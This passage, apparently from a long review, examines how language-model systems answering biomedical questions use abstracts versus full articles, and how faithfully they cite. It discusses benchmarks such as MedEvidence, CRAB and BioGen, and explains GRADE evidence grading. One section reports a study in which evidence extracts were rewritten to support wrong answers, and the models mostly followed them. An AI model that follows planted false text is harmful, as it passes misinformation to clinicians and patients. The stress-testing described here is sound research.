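| Only its main point | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| No | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Full text helped most when the abstract lacked the evidence for a statement. In this group, it improved the cited article's ranking for 47% of statements and worsened it for 8%. For example, one statement concerned a mutant's reduced sensitivity to a signalling chemical, which the abstract did not mention, and the article rose from 54th place to first when the system could search its body. About a fifth of the pairs of statements and cited articles were in this group, though that share may differ for clinical questions. A language model, Llama 3.3, assigned the labels, so some are probably wrong, but the pattern is clear.

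### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a tester runs both versions of a system on 200 questions and gets these results.

| | Abstract version right | Abstract version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Full-text version right** | 110 | 30 |
| **Full-text version wrong** | 18 | 42 |

The full-text version is right on 140 questions (70%) and the abstract version on 128 (64%), a gain of 6 points. The 152 questions on which both versions are right or both are wrong don't help to tell them apart. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the other 48. If *b* is the number that only the full-text version got right and *c* the number that only the abstract version got right, the statistic is

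(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0.

This gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 8% of the time. An exact version of the test, which is safer with small numbers, gives about 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the result is compatible with both no benefit and a large one.

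If the tester treated the results as two separate groups of 200 questions, the p-value would be about 0.20. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions. Even with pairing, the tester would need about 520 questions, rather than 200, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points with this much disagreement between the versions.

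Labels can reveal more than extra questions would. Suppose the abstracts contain the answer to 120 of the 200 questions.

| Do the abstracts contain the answer? | Questions | Only full text right | Only abstract right | Gain from full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 120 | 6 | 14 | −7 points |
| No | 80 | 24 | 4 | +25 points |
| All questions | 200 | 30 | 18 | +6 points |

The 25-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (test statistic = 14.3, p < 0.001). The 7-point loss is uncertain, but if it is real, the extra text may have distracted the model from answers it already had. Full text matters a great deal for two questions in five, but a tester who saw only the bottom row might conclude that it hardly matters.

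If a tester compares 24 models and there is no real effect, about one will still show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* addresses this by running an exact McNemar test for each model and then applying the Holm adjustment, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons. Results on questions from the same review also tend to be correlated, so 284 questions from 100 reviews provide less information than 284 unrelated ones.

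### How missing full texts shrink the measured effect

When a system can't open an article, it has only the abstract in both versions of the test, so the two prompts are identical and any difference between the answers is noise. If this happened for a random half of the 200 questions, the system would be expected to answer about 15 questions correctly only with full text and 9 only with the abstract. The measured gain would fall from 6 points to 3 and the McNemar statistic from 3.0 to 1.5, even though full text was just as useful wherever the system had it.

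In Wang and colleagues' test with the amoeba, missing articles slightly reduced the measured benefit of full text. Among statements that the abstracts did not support, full text raised the share of cited articles that appeared in the first 1,000 results from 78% to 97% when the set was limited to statements with an available article. The share rose only to 95% on the whole set, where about 10% of these statements had no full text.

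The dilution is harder to estimate when a question depends on several articles. If 35% of articles are available in full and availability is random, a question that needs three articles will have the full text of all three 4% of the time and of none 27% of the time. Usually, the model will get a mixture of abstracts and full texts, and it may give more weight to the longer texts.

The simplest solution is to limit the main analysis to questions for which the full text of every article is available, as *ScholarCatalyst* does, and report the result for all questions separately. The main result estimates how much full text can help, while the result for all questions estimates the performance users will get. The main result may not apply to paywalled research, since open articles are not a random sample of the literature.

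### MedEvidence: 24 models and the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

The most detailed comparison on clinical questions uses MedEvidence, a test that Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* Its 284 questions come from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how two treatments compare on one outcome, such as whether children with ear infections get more pain relief from anti-inflammatory drugs than from a placebo. The model chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. It receives the studies that the reviewers used, so it doesn't have to search for them, but it doesn't receive the review itself.

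Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models from 2025 and earlier. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. All 24 models got the same 53 questions wrong. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not consistently do better. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were built from, and usually did worse.

Accuracy varied with three features of the evidence:

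- **Length.** Most models did worse when the studies were longer, but those with more than 100 billion parameters did not show a consistent decline. The number of studies made no clear difference.
- **Evidence certainty.** Accuracy rose steadily with the reviewers' confidence in the finding. Models rarely answered "uncertain effect", even when that was correct, and often chose "no difference" instead.
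- **Agreement among sources.** DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study pointed to the review's answer on its own, and on 41% when none did.

The last result is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues measured agreement by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from each study separately. If the model had already got the right answer from each study, it was likely to do well on all of them together. The 41% is more informative, because on those questions the model had to combine the studies or discount them, as the reviewers did, and it usually failed.

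Polzak and colleagues also tried a more elaborate prompt, which had the model summarise each article, noting the study's design, population and level of evidence, and then answer from the summaries. This helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 points. The summaries may have left out details that DeepSeek V3 could use when it read the articles directly. But the prompt also included instructions to grade the evidence and take the role of a Cochrane reviewer, so the summaries may not explain the whole drop.

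Polzak and colleagues also ran the test with abstracts only. Most of the weakest models did better than they had with full text, and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, gained 24.8 points. The best models usually did better with full text, but the differences were much smaller. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 4.8 points higher with full text.

### Why the MedEvidence results are hard to interpret

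The comparison changed more than the amount of text, so it doesn't establish the obvious explanation for the results, which may still be true, that full text helps strong models but is too much for weak ones.

Only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, so for about two-thirds of them the models read only the abstract in both versions. DeepSeek R1's overall gain of 4.8 points could therefore be much smaller than its gain on the questions that had any full text. If those were only a third of the questions, the gain on them would be about 14 points.

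Polzak and colleagues also selected questions in a way that favoured abstracts. They kept a question only if the available text of the studies gave enough figures to answer it. They most often rejected questions because the abstracts left out the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it. This makes sense in a test of whether models can match reviewers, since no model could answer without the data. But it removes many of the questions on which full text would have helped most, if it had been available.

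When the articles didn't fit in a model's context window, the system had the model refine its answer one chunk at a time. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B had a limit of 16,000 tokens, compared with 131,000 for DeepSeek R1, so some of its full-text answers were produced this way. Only about a fifth of the questions had 15,000 tokens or more of text, however, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain of 24.8 points.

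Invalid answers may explain more of the difference. The scoring program accepted only an exact match with one of the five options, and it even rejected a correct answer from DeepSeek V3 because the model had put the word in bold. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions, so it lost more than 40 percentage points to invalid answers alone. If shorter prompts made it use the right format more often, its score would rise even if it understood the evidence no better. To separate the two effects, a tester should report both accuracy and the share of valid answers for each version.

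The gain for DeepSeek R1 is less open to these objections, but it is small. On 284 questions, 4.8 points is a net gain of about 14 correct answers. By McNemar's test, that would be significant only if the two versions differed in correctness on at most 51 questions. DeepSeek R1 is also one of 24 models, and Polzak and colleagues chose it as an example of a benefit.

The weak models' losses are probably the least relevant result now, because current models handle long inputs and formatting instructions much better. The benefit for strong models is more likely to hold for current models, but its size is unknown.

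### When the model has the full text and ignores it

Question 198 in MedEvidence shows that access to full text is not enough. It asks whether daily testing or ten days of isolation at home led to more PCR-confirmed infections of any kind, when schools applied these policies to pupils and staff who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19. Those tested daily could keep attending school. The Cochrane reviewers considered the effect uncertain because much of the staff testing data was missing and the confidence interval was wide and included the possibility of no effect. Staff test results were available for only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing.

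The one relevant article was available in full, so the models had essentially the same information as the reviewers. All 24 still got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither the missing data nor the wide interval as a reason for doubt. It also used the result for infections with symptoms, although the question asked about all infections.

An abstract-only system might have made the same mistakes. With the full text, a better model or prompt could correct them, but a system that reads only the abstract can't find data the abstract leaves out.

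### Affinage: more findings but no better summaries

Affinage, a pipeline by Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), writes descriptions of what human genes do. It collects the abstracts of papers about a gene, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, extracts the findings that rest on direct experiments. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the description from those findings alone. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman have run the pipeline on 19,293 genes. They had another model compare the descriptions with the entries in UniProt, a standard reference database. Among the genes for which that model chose one over the other, it chose Affinage's description 99.1% of the time.

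They then tested whether full text would improve the descriptions, using 100 genes, about half of them chosen because they were difficult. They obtained the full text of about 46% of the papers. For the 76 genes that had a substantial description in both versions, the number of extracted findings rose by 16.2%, from 925 to 1,075, or about two more per gene. Extracting the findings used about 15 times as many tokens as with abstracts only.

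The extra findings didn't lead to better descriptions, according to the model that judged them. It rated the full-text version better in 20 pairs, the abstract version better in 24, and the two as tied in 33. The difference between 20 and 24 could easily be due to chance. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman concluded that abstracts are the right default for a project of this size, and that selecting the relevant results sections would be a more promising way to use full text.

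Their conclusion seems reasonable for this task, but the test could easily have missed an improvement. More than half of the papers had no full text, so the gain in findings might have been about twice as large with complete access. The descriptions are also condensed. In an earlier test on the same 100 genes, those by Opus 4.8 averaged only 4.9 claims that the sources supported, compared with 7.8 for an older model. With about 14 findings to choose from instead of 12, the model may have left out the new ones, so that the judge was comparing two descriptions with much the same content.

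Di Bernardo and Cheeseman also checked that the descriptions came from the papers and not from the model's memory. This matters for any comparison of this kind, because a model that already knows the answer would do equally well with either text. They ran two probes with 18 genes each:

- **No papers.** The model received the gene's name but no literature. It declined to write a description all 18 times.
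- **The wrong papers.** The model received one gene's name and another gene's abstracts. It never cited a paper from outside the set it had been given. It declined eight times and wrote ten descriptions based on the wrong gene's papers.

These are good signs that the model relied on the text, although it could have used information from its training without citing an outside paper. The ten descriptions also show that a model may faithfully summarise articles on the wrong subject. The same probes would be useful for testing clinical systems, for example by pairing a question about one drug with trials of another.

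### Why clinical questions may need full text more

A general description of a gene doesn't need most of the details in any one paper. Researchers usually put the main mechanism in the abstract because they want to announce it, and later papers often repeat it. If one abstract omits the mechanism, another may include it.

Another MedEvidence question that all 24 models got wrong was whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue more than a placebo does. The only relevant study was a trial in people with Parkinson's disease. According to its abstract, fatigue fell significantly in patients on the drug, while the smaller improvement on placebo was not significant. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug worked. But the question requires comparing the two groups, and when the reviewers did this directly, they found no significant difference. A model that read only the abstract could not have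 repeated their calculation, because the abstract didn't give the numbers for the placebo group.

Using more abstracts won't necessarily solve this. If researchers tend to leave out harms and emphasise benefits, ten abstracts will share that bias, and a summary of all ten may look more convincing than a summary of one.

Di Bernardo and Cheeseman's quality measure may also miss differences that matter to a clinician. Their judge chose the better of two descriptions overall. An answer about a drug could be well written and accurate but leave out a serious side effect, and a judge without a list of required facts might not notice. Counting the must-have statements in each answer would be a more suitable test.

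The cost of using 15 times as many tokens is also easier to justify for a clinician who needs an answer from five trials than for an analysis of 19,293 genes, where it is a serious expense.

### Simplified summaries and fact-checking

Two other comparisons from 2026 seem to favour abstracts, but neither tested anything close to clinical question answering. Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Abstracts or full text?*, had two models write summaries of biomedical articles for the general public. Summaries from abstracts scored better overall on a mixture of readability, similarity to a human-written summary and factual consistency. Without further training, the models also ran 5.3 times faster on abstracts. But both models were small, with about a billion parameters each, and a summary for the public mostly needs the main finding, which the abstract already gives.

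*DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a cited article supports a claim. It reads the abstract first and, if that isn't enough to decide, retrieves the full text and selects the two most relevant passages. It decided 67% of cases from the abstract and scored 4.5 points higher than the best system that read only abstracts.

The test has only 91 claims, so 4.5 points is about four claims. The test may also be unfair to full text, because its labels describe whether the abstract supports the claim. If the abstract doesn't address a claim but the body of the article supports it, a system that correctly finds the evidence is marked wrong.

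Reading the abstract first saves money only if the model can tell when the abstract is insufficient, and models differ in this. When Sadeghi and colleagues gave models only abstracts, GPT-5.4 was cautious and answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. In a two-stage system, this takes more time but does little harm, because the model goes on to read the article. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the more dangerous mistake of judging that the abstract supported a claim when there was not enough information, which it did for 34% of such claims. A two-stage system that relied on it would have stopped without reading the article.

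The same thing could happen with a question about side effects if the abstract says only that patients "tolerated the drug well". The model may take this as a complete answer and never open the article, where a table might show that one patient in ten stopped treatment. For questions about harms, missing data or subgroups, a system should read the full text whenever it can, even if the abstract seems to answer the question.

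## Answers and citations that depart from the retrieved evidence

A system can find the right article, give the model the right paragraph, and still produce an answer that doesn't follow from it. This happens in four main ways:

1. The model ignores good evidence in favour of what it learned in training. Suppose most of the trials in its training data found that a drug works, but the search returns a newer and larger trial that found no benefit. The model may still answer that the drug works.
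2. The model follows irrelevant or false text. One question in *CRAB* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asks who is more likely to catch *Salmonella* and become severely ill. A retrieved page explained that people can catch it by handling contaminated food, and a model answered that people who handle contaminated food are more likely to catch it. The page was about how the infection spreads, not who is most vulnerable to it.
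3. The model joins sources into a claim that none of them makes. One trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure, and another study finds fewer strokes in people with lower blood pressure. The model writes that the drug prevents strokes and cites both.
4. The model cites a source that doesn't support the sentence, as GPT-4o did when it cited a study that used 400 mg of ibuprofen as evidence that 400 mg was the safest dose.

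Joined claims are hard to catch because each citation supports part of the sentence. Combining sources is acceptable, and reviewers do it often, but the answer has to present the result as an inference. A better answer in the example would state that the drug lowers blood pressure, which may reduce the risk of stroke, but that neither study measured strokes in people taking it.

A model sometimes cites an article for a claim about a topic even after stating that the article doesn't cover that topic. When Zhong and colleagues asked how COVID-19 affects pregnant women, DeepSeek-R1 used an article linking certain small RNA molecules to the severity of the disease. It wrote that the article did not address pregnancy, but still cited it for the idea that the mechanisms in the article may worsen the mother's health.

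### True but unfaithful, and faithful but false

Suppose a search returns only one article, from 2015, which gives a drug's maximum daily dose as 40 mg. Regulators have since lowered the limit to 20 mg, and the model learned this in training. If the model answers "20 mg" and cites the article, its answer is true but unfaithful to the article, whereas "40 mg" would be faithful but false.

If an article gives an outdated dose limit and the model supplies the current one from memory, the model's answer is better for a patient about to take the drug. But a reader who opens the article will find a different number and can't tell whether the model used newer information or made a mistake. On another question, the model's memory may be the outdated source. The most useful answer would give the article's figure and date, warn that the limit may have changed, and prompt another search.

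### Tests in which retrieval barely helped

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. The models answered both without documents and with the top five results from one of four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and patients' questions with doctors' replies. The team also tried four search methods. The best combination usually improved scores by only one or two points, and the choice of model mattered much more than the search method or collection.

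Seven of the ten sets call for written answers, which the researchers scored mainly with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of the wording matches a reference answer. No collection raised the average score by more than 1.2 points out of 100. But on BioASQ, whose questions concern published research, PubMed abstracts raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 21.9 to 29.0. Most of the other sets use questions from the public and reference answers from sources such as Reddit and WebMD, and a PubMed abstract is unlikely to help a model match that wording. The average therefore probably understates how much retrieval helps with questions about research, although the BioASQ set had only 80 questions.

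The other three sets are multiple-choice, mostly from medical exams, and retrieval often lowered accuracy on them. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 75.7% to between 69% and 72%, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-70B already scored 86.4% without documents, so it had little to gain.

A smaller experiment is more informative because it used only questions for which the search had succeeded. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose 100 yes, no or maybe questions from PubMedQA, a set based on PubMed abstracts. For each question, a model judge had decided that every search method retrieved enough information to answer it. They then added 20 unrelated documents to test whether the models would be distracted. The table shows accuracy with BM25 search.

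| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | The same, plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The two Llama models clearly benefited from the evidence, while the other three gained little or nothing. With only 100 questions, the changes for Mistral and Qwen could be due to chance.

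With the unrelated documents added, every model did worse than it had with no documents. All five scored below the 33% or so expected from random guessing among three answers. They seem to have favoured a particular wrong answer, perhaps "maybe", or given answers that the scoring didn't recognise. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 35% even with the evidence and no unrelated documents, so poor use of evidence may not be its only problem.

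Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use evidence, but acknowledge that they didn't measure this directly. The models they tested all date from 2024, and none of the collections contained full articles. Stronger models seem to benefit much more from good evidence. GPT-5, for example, gained more than 20 points when given the right abstract in the test described earlier. The results from Nourbakhsh and colleagues are a good reason to test a small model's use of evidence before building a pipeline around it, but they are weak evidence about current frontier models.

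### How often models override good evidence

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, tried to separate failures of search from failures to use what the search found. They had GPT-4o mini split 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 sub-questions, then retrieved five passages for each sub-question. Three models answered every sub-question in three ways: from the passages alone, from their own knowledge alone, and from both. When restricted to the passages, a model had to decline if they didn't support an answer.

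By comparing the three answers, the researchers put each sub-question into one of five categories. The shares are averages over the three models.

| Category | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The model fails from memory but succeeds from the passages alone | 38.1% |
| Overridden | The model fails from the passages alone but succeeds when it can use its own knowledge | 28.4% |
| Robust | The model succeeds all three ways | 19.0% |
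| Misaligned | The passages are on the topic but contradict or don't support the answer | 7.5% |
| Evidence failure | The search finds nothing relevant, and the model declines to answer from the passages | 7.0% |

Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models ignore relevant evidence four times as often as the search fails to find any. The definition of "overridden" doesn't justify this conclusion, because a model will also fail to answer correctly from the passages but succeed from memory when the passages are on the right topic but lack the answer. In that case the search has failed, and the model hasn't ignored any relevant evidence.

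The paper's worked example, from a general-knowledge test, has this problem. One sub-question asks whether the American football player Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy. The retrieved passages were similar to the question, but the model declined to answer from them and then answered correctly from memory. The researchers labelled this "overridden", but explained that the evidence did not fully support the answer.

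The results for individual models raise another doubt. All three models apparently received the same passages, so the search should have found nothing for about the same share of sub-questions in each case.

| Model | Evidence failure | Overridden | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.6% | 12.5% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.2% | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.1% | 38.2% | 38.3% |

Evidence failure was about a hundred times as common for Gemini as for the other two, yet the sums are similar. The most likely explanation is that the method puts mostly the same cases into different categories depending on how a model responds. The 28.4% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often these models ignored good evidence than as an estimate. For a reliable estimate, people would have to read the passages, mark which ones contain the answer, and count the model's failures only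 on those.

The study provides good evidence that forcing a model to rely only on its passages can make its answers less accurate. On complex medical questions, Gemini's answers had an F1 score of 0.18 for word overlap with the reference answer when it used only the passages, 0.34 when it used only its memory and 0.36 when it used both. Some of those better answers would be true but unfaithful, so part of the improvement in accuracy comes from answers that a reader can't check against the passages.

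### Models that follow false text

Another way to test whether a model relies on its training or the text is to make the two conflict. In *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bondarenko and Viehweger (2024) tested Gemma 2, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B this way on 2,400 BioASQ questions. They had a model rewrite the extracts experts had chosen as evidence to support a wrong answer.

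| Text in the prompt | Correct answers, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 54% to 65% |
| Extracts chosen by experts | 78% to 80% |
| Extracts rewritten to support a wrong answer | 16% to 19% |

The four models did almost equally well with correct extracts, although their scores differed by 11 points without any. But with false extracts written by Llama, they answered only 4% to 6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 72% to 86% with no text. The false extracts must therefore have changed correct answers to wrong ones on most of these questions.

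This is the opposite of overriding the evidence, because the models followed the text they were given and produced answers that were faithful to it but false. The prompt probably contributed, because Bondarenko and Viehweger told the models that they could assume the text was accurate and should use as much of it as possible. The result may not apply to current models or other prompts, and few articles are written to support a known falsehood.

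A pipeline's designer still has to decide what the model should do when a document contradicts the answer the model would give from memory. Telling the model to follow every document discourages answers from memory, but it also removes a possible defence against bad documents. It seems safer to have the model report the document's finding and state separately that it conflicts with the model's own answer. The system can then search for more evidence, and the reader can see the conflict.

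### Models that use irrelevant references

Irrelevant text is a more common problem than deliberate falsehood, because almost every search returns some. CRAB tests whether models can leave it out. Biomedical experts wrote 100 questions, available in English, French, German and Chinese, and sorted the search results for each into those that could help answer it and those that couldn't. Where the irrelevant results were too easy to spot, the researchers found harder ones by searching with a slightly changed question. For a question about how the flu drug oseltamivir works, for example, they searched for what it treats.

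In the main test, the model typically receives two relevant and three irrelevant references in random order and writes an answer with citations. The table shows the English results.

| Model | Relevant references cited | Irrelevant references left uncited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 68% |
| o3-mini | 81% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 54% |
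| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 36% |

The newer models from OpenAI and Google were worse at leaving out irrelevant references. In all four languages, GPT-5 cited more of the relevant references than GPT-4o did, but also more of the irrelevant ones. In English, 54% of the references GPT-5 cited were relevant; if a model cited every reference, the figure would be 40%.

The researchers then had the models label each reference as relevant or irrelevant, without writing an answer. Most did better at this. On the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant references, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 55.9 to 73.6 and GPT-5 from 66.0 to 72.6. These models can apparently recognise many irrelevant references but still use them when writing answers, which is a good reason to add a separate relevance step like the one in Clinfo.ai. That step wouldn't help every model, since Gemini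 1.5 Pro scored slightly higher when writing than when labelling.

An answer can cite an irrelevant reference without being wrong, for example by mentioning it as background or explaining why it doesn't apply. But when experts checked the text before each of Gemini 1.5 Pro's citations, its overall score barely changed, so such cases seem to have been rare for that model. CRAB also doesn't test whether a relevant reference supports the sentence that cites it.

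### Citations that do not support the sentence

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A real trial in healthy young adults might support a sentence about a drug's side effects but be inadequate for a doctor treating a frail 85-year-old.

Models still get citation details wrong. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons, only 49.34% of ChatGPT-5's citations matched the PubMed record in every detail. The study treats this as an upper bound on the share of reliable citations, because it didn't check whether the articles supported the claims. This bound is a little too low, since a citation with a typing error counted as wrong but might still lead to a useful article. A pipeline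 can avoid most of these errors by copying references from the database instead of having the model write them.

A model can cite a real source that does not support its claim. SourceCheckup, a 2025 method for checking medical citations, tests whether the sources a model cites support the statements in its response. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that, in SourceCheckup's tests, answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval.

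*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, describes a task from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams run their systems on shared tasks. The systems answered 30 health questions based on requests from the public to the National Library of Medicine. Each answer could have up to 250 words, and each sentence could cite up to three abstracts from a set of about 27 million in PubMed.

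Experts fully assessed 17 entries. Depending on the entry, 23% to 92% of the citations supported their sentences, and 1% to 7% contradicted them. The table shows five of the entries.

| Model and team | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with a supporting citation | Citations that contradict their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Amsterdam | 92% | 74% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, "dal" | 86% | 85% | 4.4% |
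| Llama 3.3 70B, Amsterdam | 79% | 88% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5, "hltcoe-rerank" | 70% | 75% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "uniud" | 23% | 31% | 3.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B had both the best and worst support rates, in two different pipelines. The search probably explains much of the difference, because 93% of the articles cited in the Amsterdam entry were relevant to the question, compared with 50% in the other pipeline. The experts still judged 93% of the weaker pipeline's answers acceptable, meaning they answered the question at least in part. A reader could easily have found those answers helpful without noticing that most of the citations were useless.

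The first two columns measure different things, and a tester needs both because a system can raise its support rate by citing only the easiest sentences. *Generating Long-Form Answers to Biomedical Questions*, by Bakker and Kamps, describes the two Amsterdam entries, which used the same search and prompt. The smaller model's citations were more often right, but the larger model left fewer sentences without support.

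GPT-5's entry covered 45% of the points that experts considered necessary, more than any other entry, but three in ten of its citations didn't support their sentences. An automatic judge, however, put the support rate at 94%. Many later entries have only automatic scores, some as high as 98%, so those scores aren't evidence that systems have improved.

BioGen covers only abstracts, and only models from 2025 or earlier. For newer models, the closest evidence is the study by Singha Roy and colleagues described earlier, in which a model judge rated more than a quarter of the main conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models as overstated. An overstated claim may still have some support in its source, so this figure isn't directly comparable with BioGen's.

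A single label for each sentence can also hide a partly unsupported claim. In an example from Bakker and Kamps, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that a certain brain injury on an MRI report is a concern and that the patient should discuss it with a doctor. It cited two articles that, judging by their titles, are about what MRI can diagnose and predict. They may well support the concern, but probably not the advice. As a remedy, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) describes splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one against the source passages.

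### Why a whole article is harder to check than a passage

A 250-word abstract takes about a minute to read. At the same speed, the median HIV paper in Tao and colleagues' test, at roughly 3,800 words, would take about 15 minutes. If a ten-sentence answer cites 20 different sources, two per sentence, a reader would need about 20 minutes to read all the abstracts and about five hours to read the full articles.

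A citation that doesn't support its claim takes longer to check than one that does, because the reader has to look through the whole article instead of stopping at the first supporting sentence or table. A hurried reader may give up and assume that the support is somewhere in the text.

Full articles also report findings from other studies. Suppose the introduction to a trial report mentions that earlier studies linked a drug to fewer strokes, and a model cites the trial report for this. The statement is in the article, but the trial itself may have measured only blood pressure. The reader would think the trial had tested the claim, when the evidence is in earlier studies that the model may not have been given.

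Citing the exact passage makes checking much faster. A pipeline can also require the model to copy the sentence that supports each claim. A program then searches the article for that sentence, allowing for some words and symbols garbled by PDF extraction, and rejects the claim if the sentence is missing. This catches invented quotations, and the reader can compare the claim with the evidence in a few seconds.

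An exact quotation can lack the information needed to interpret it. In the invented gout trial, the model might claim that nine patients on 50 mg had raised liver enzymes and quote the report: "At week 12, nine patients in group B had raised liver enzymes." But group B took 100 mg, so the quotation doesn't support the claim. To check this, the reader also needs the sentence that defines the groups.

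Quotations also don't show how the model reached its answer. It may have generated the claim from its training and then selected a sentence that seemed to support it. Readers can still check the claim against the quotation, but the model may have missed better evidence elsewhere in the article.

To catch selective quotation, a system has to search for text that contradicts or qualifies the claim, as well as text that supports it. The 2025 BioGen track tested a version of this across articles by making finding contradictory citations a main objective (*Negation is Not Semantic*, 2026). The best of the entries that experts assessed was the organisers' own simple baseline, and its precision for contradicting articles was only about 8%. Searching one article for a qualifying sentence should be easier than searching 27 million abstracts, and a model with a large context window can reread the whole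 article with only that task.

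## Weak, conflicting and retracted studies

An answer can report every source accurately and still mislead. Suppose a model writes, "Two trials found that the drug reduces migraine days, and one found no significant difference." The findings and citations are correct, but the third trial had 1,600 patients and the other two had 64 each, so a reader who gives the trials equal weight will probably reach the wrong conclusion.

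Studies also differ in design. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so the groups should be alike in other ways. In an observational study, patients and doctors choose the treatment, and those who take the drug may have been healthier to begin with. Even a randomised trial has some risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how it was run could distort its result. For example, patients who know they are taking the real drug may report fewer migraines.

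### Grading the evidence

GRADE gives reviewers a common way to take all this into account. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, describe its essentials. Reviewers grade all the evidence on one outcome together, so the same drug can have high certainty for preventing migraines and very low certainty for liver damage. Randomised trials start at high certainty, as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4*, and other studies start at low. Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five problems:

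- **Risk of bias.** The studies have flaws in their conduct.
- **Inconsistency.** Their results differ without a good explanation.
- **Indirectness.** Their patients, treatments or outcomes don't match the question.
- **Imprecision.** The estimate is too uncertain to settle the question.
- **Publication bias.** Studies with unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished.

They can also raise the grade of rigorous non-randomised studies if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

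Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind about 3,000 clinical claims without showing them the studies. Six models gave no usable answers. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four grades. Most of the reference grades came from an automatic score for single trials, so the exact figure means little. Even so, a pipeline shouldn't rely on a model of this kind to grade a finding from memory.

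### "No effect" and "uncertain effect"

Imprecision is the easiest of the five problems to misreport. Suppose two trials test different migraine drugs, and patients consider one fewer migraine day a month the smallest benefit worth having (the "minimal important difference" in GRADE). Both trials estimate a benefit of 0.1 fewer migraine days a month, but one trial has a hundred times as many participants.

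| | Large trial | Small trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per group | 3,200 | 32 |
| Estimated effect | 0.1 fewer days | 0.1 fewer days |
| Standard error | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.3 fewer to 0.1 more | 2.1 fewer to 1.9 more |
| p-value | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the large trial, even the favourable end of the interval is a reduction of well under one day, so the drug makes little or no difference. The small trial's result is uncertain because its interval includes both two fewer migraine days a month, which patients would welcome, and nearly two more.

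*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instructs reviewers to lower the certainty of evidence for imprecision if the interval crosses the minimal important difference for benefit or harm. The small trial's interval crosses both thresholds.

Both abstracts could correctly report "no significant difference", but a model that concludes "the drug does not work" would be right about one drug and unjustified about the other. The p-value doesn't help, because it is higher in the less informative trial. To distinguish the two cases, the model needs the confidence interval and some idea of how large a difference would matter. This probably helps explain why the models tested by Polzak and colleagues so often answered "no difference" when Cochrane reviewers had judged the effect uncertain.

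### Combining trials that disagree

Reviewers combine trials by giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the simplest method, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, and

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights.

Here are the three trials from the opening example.

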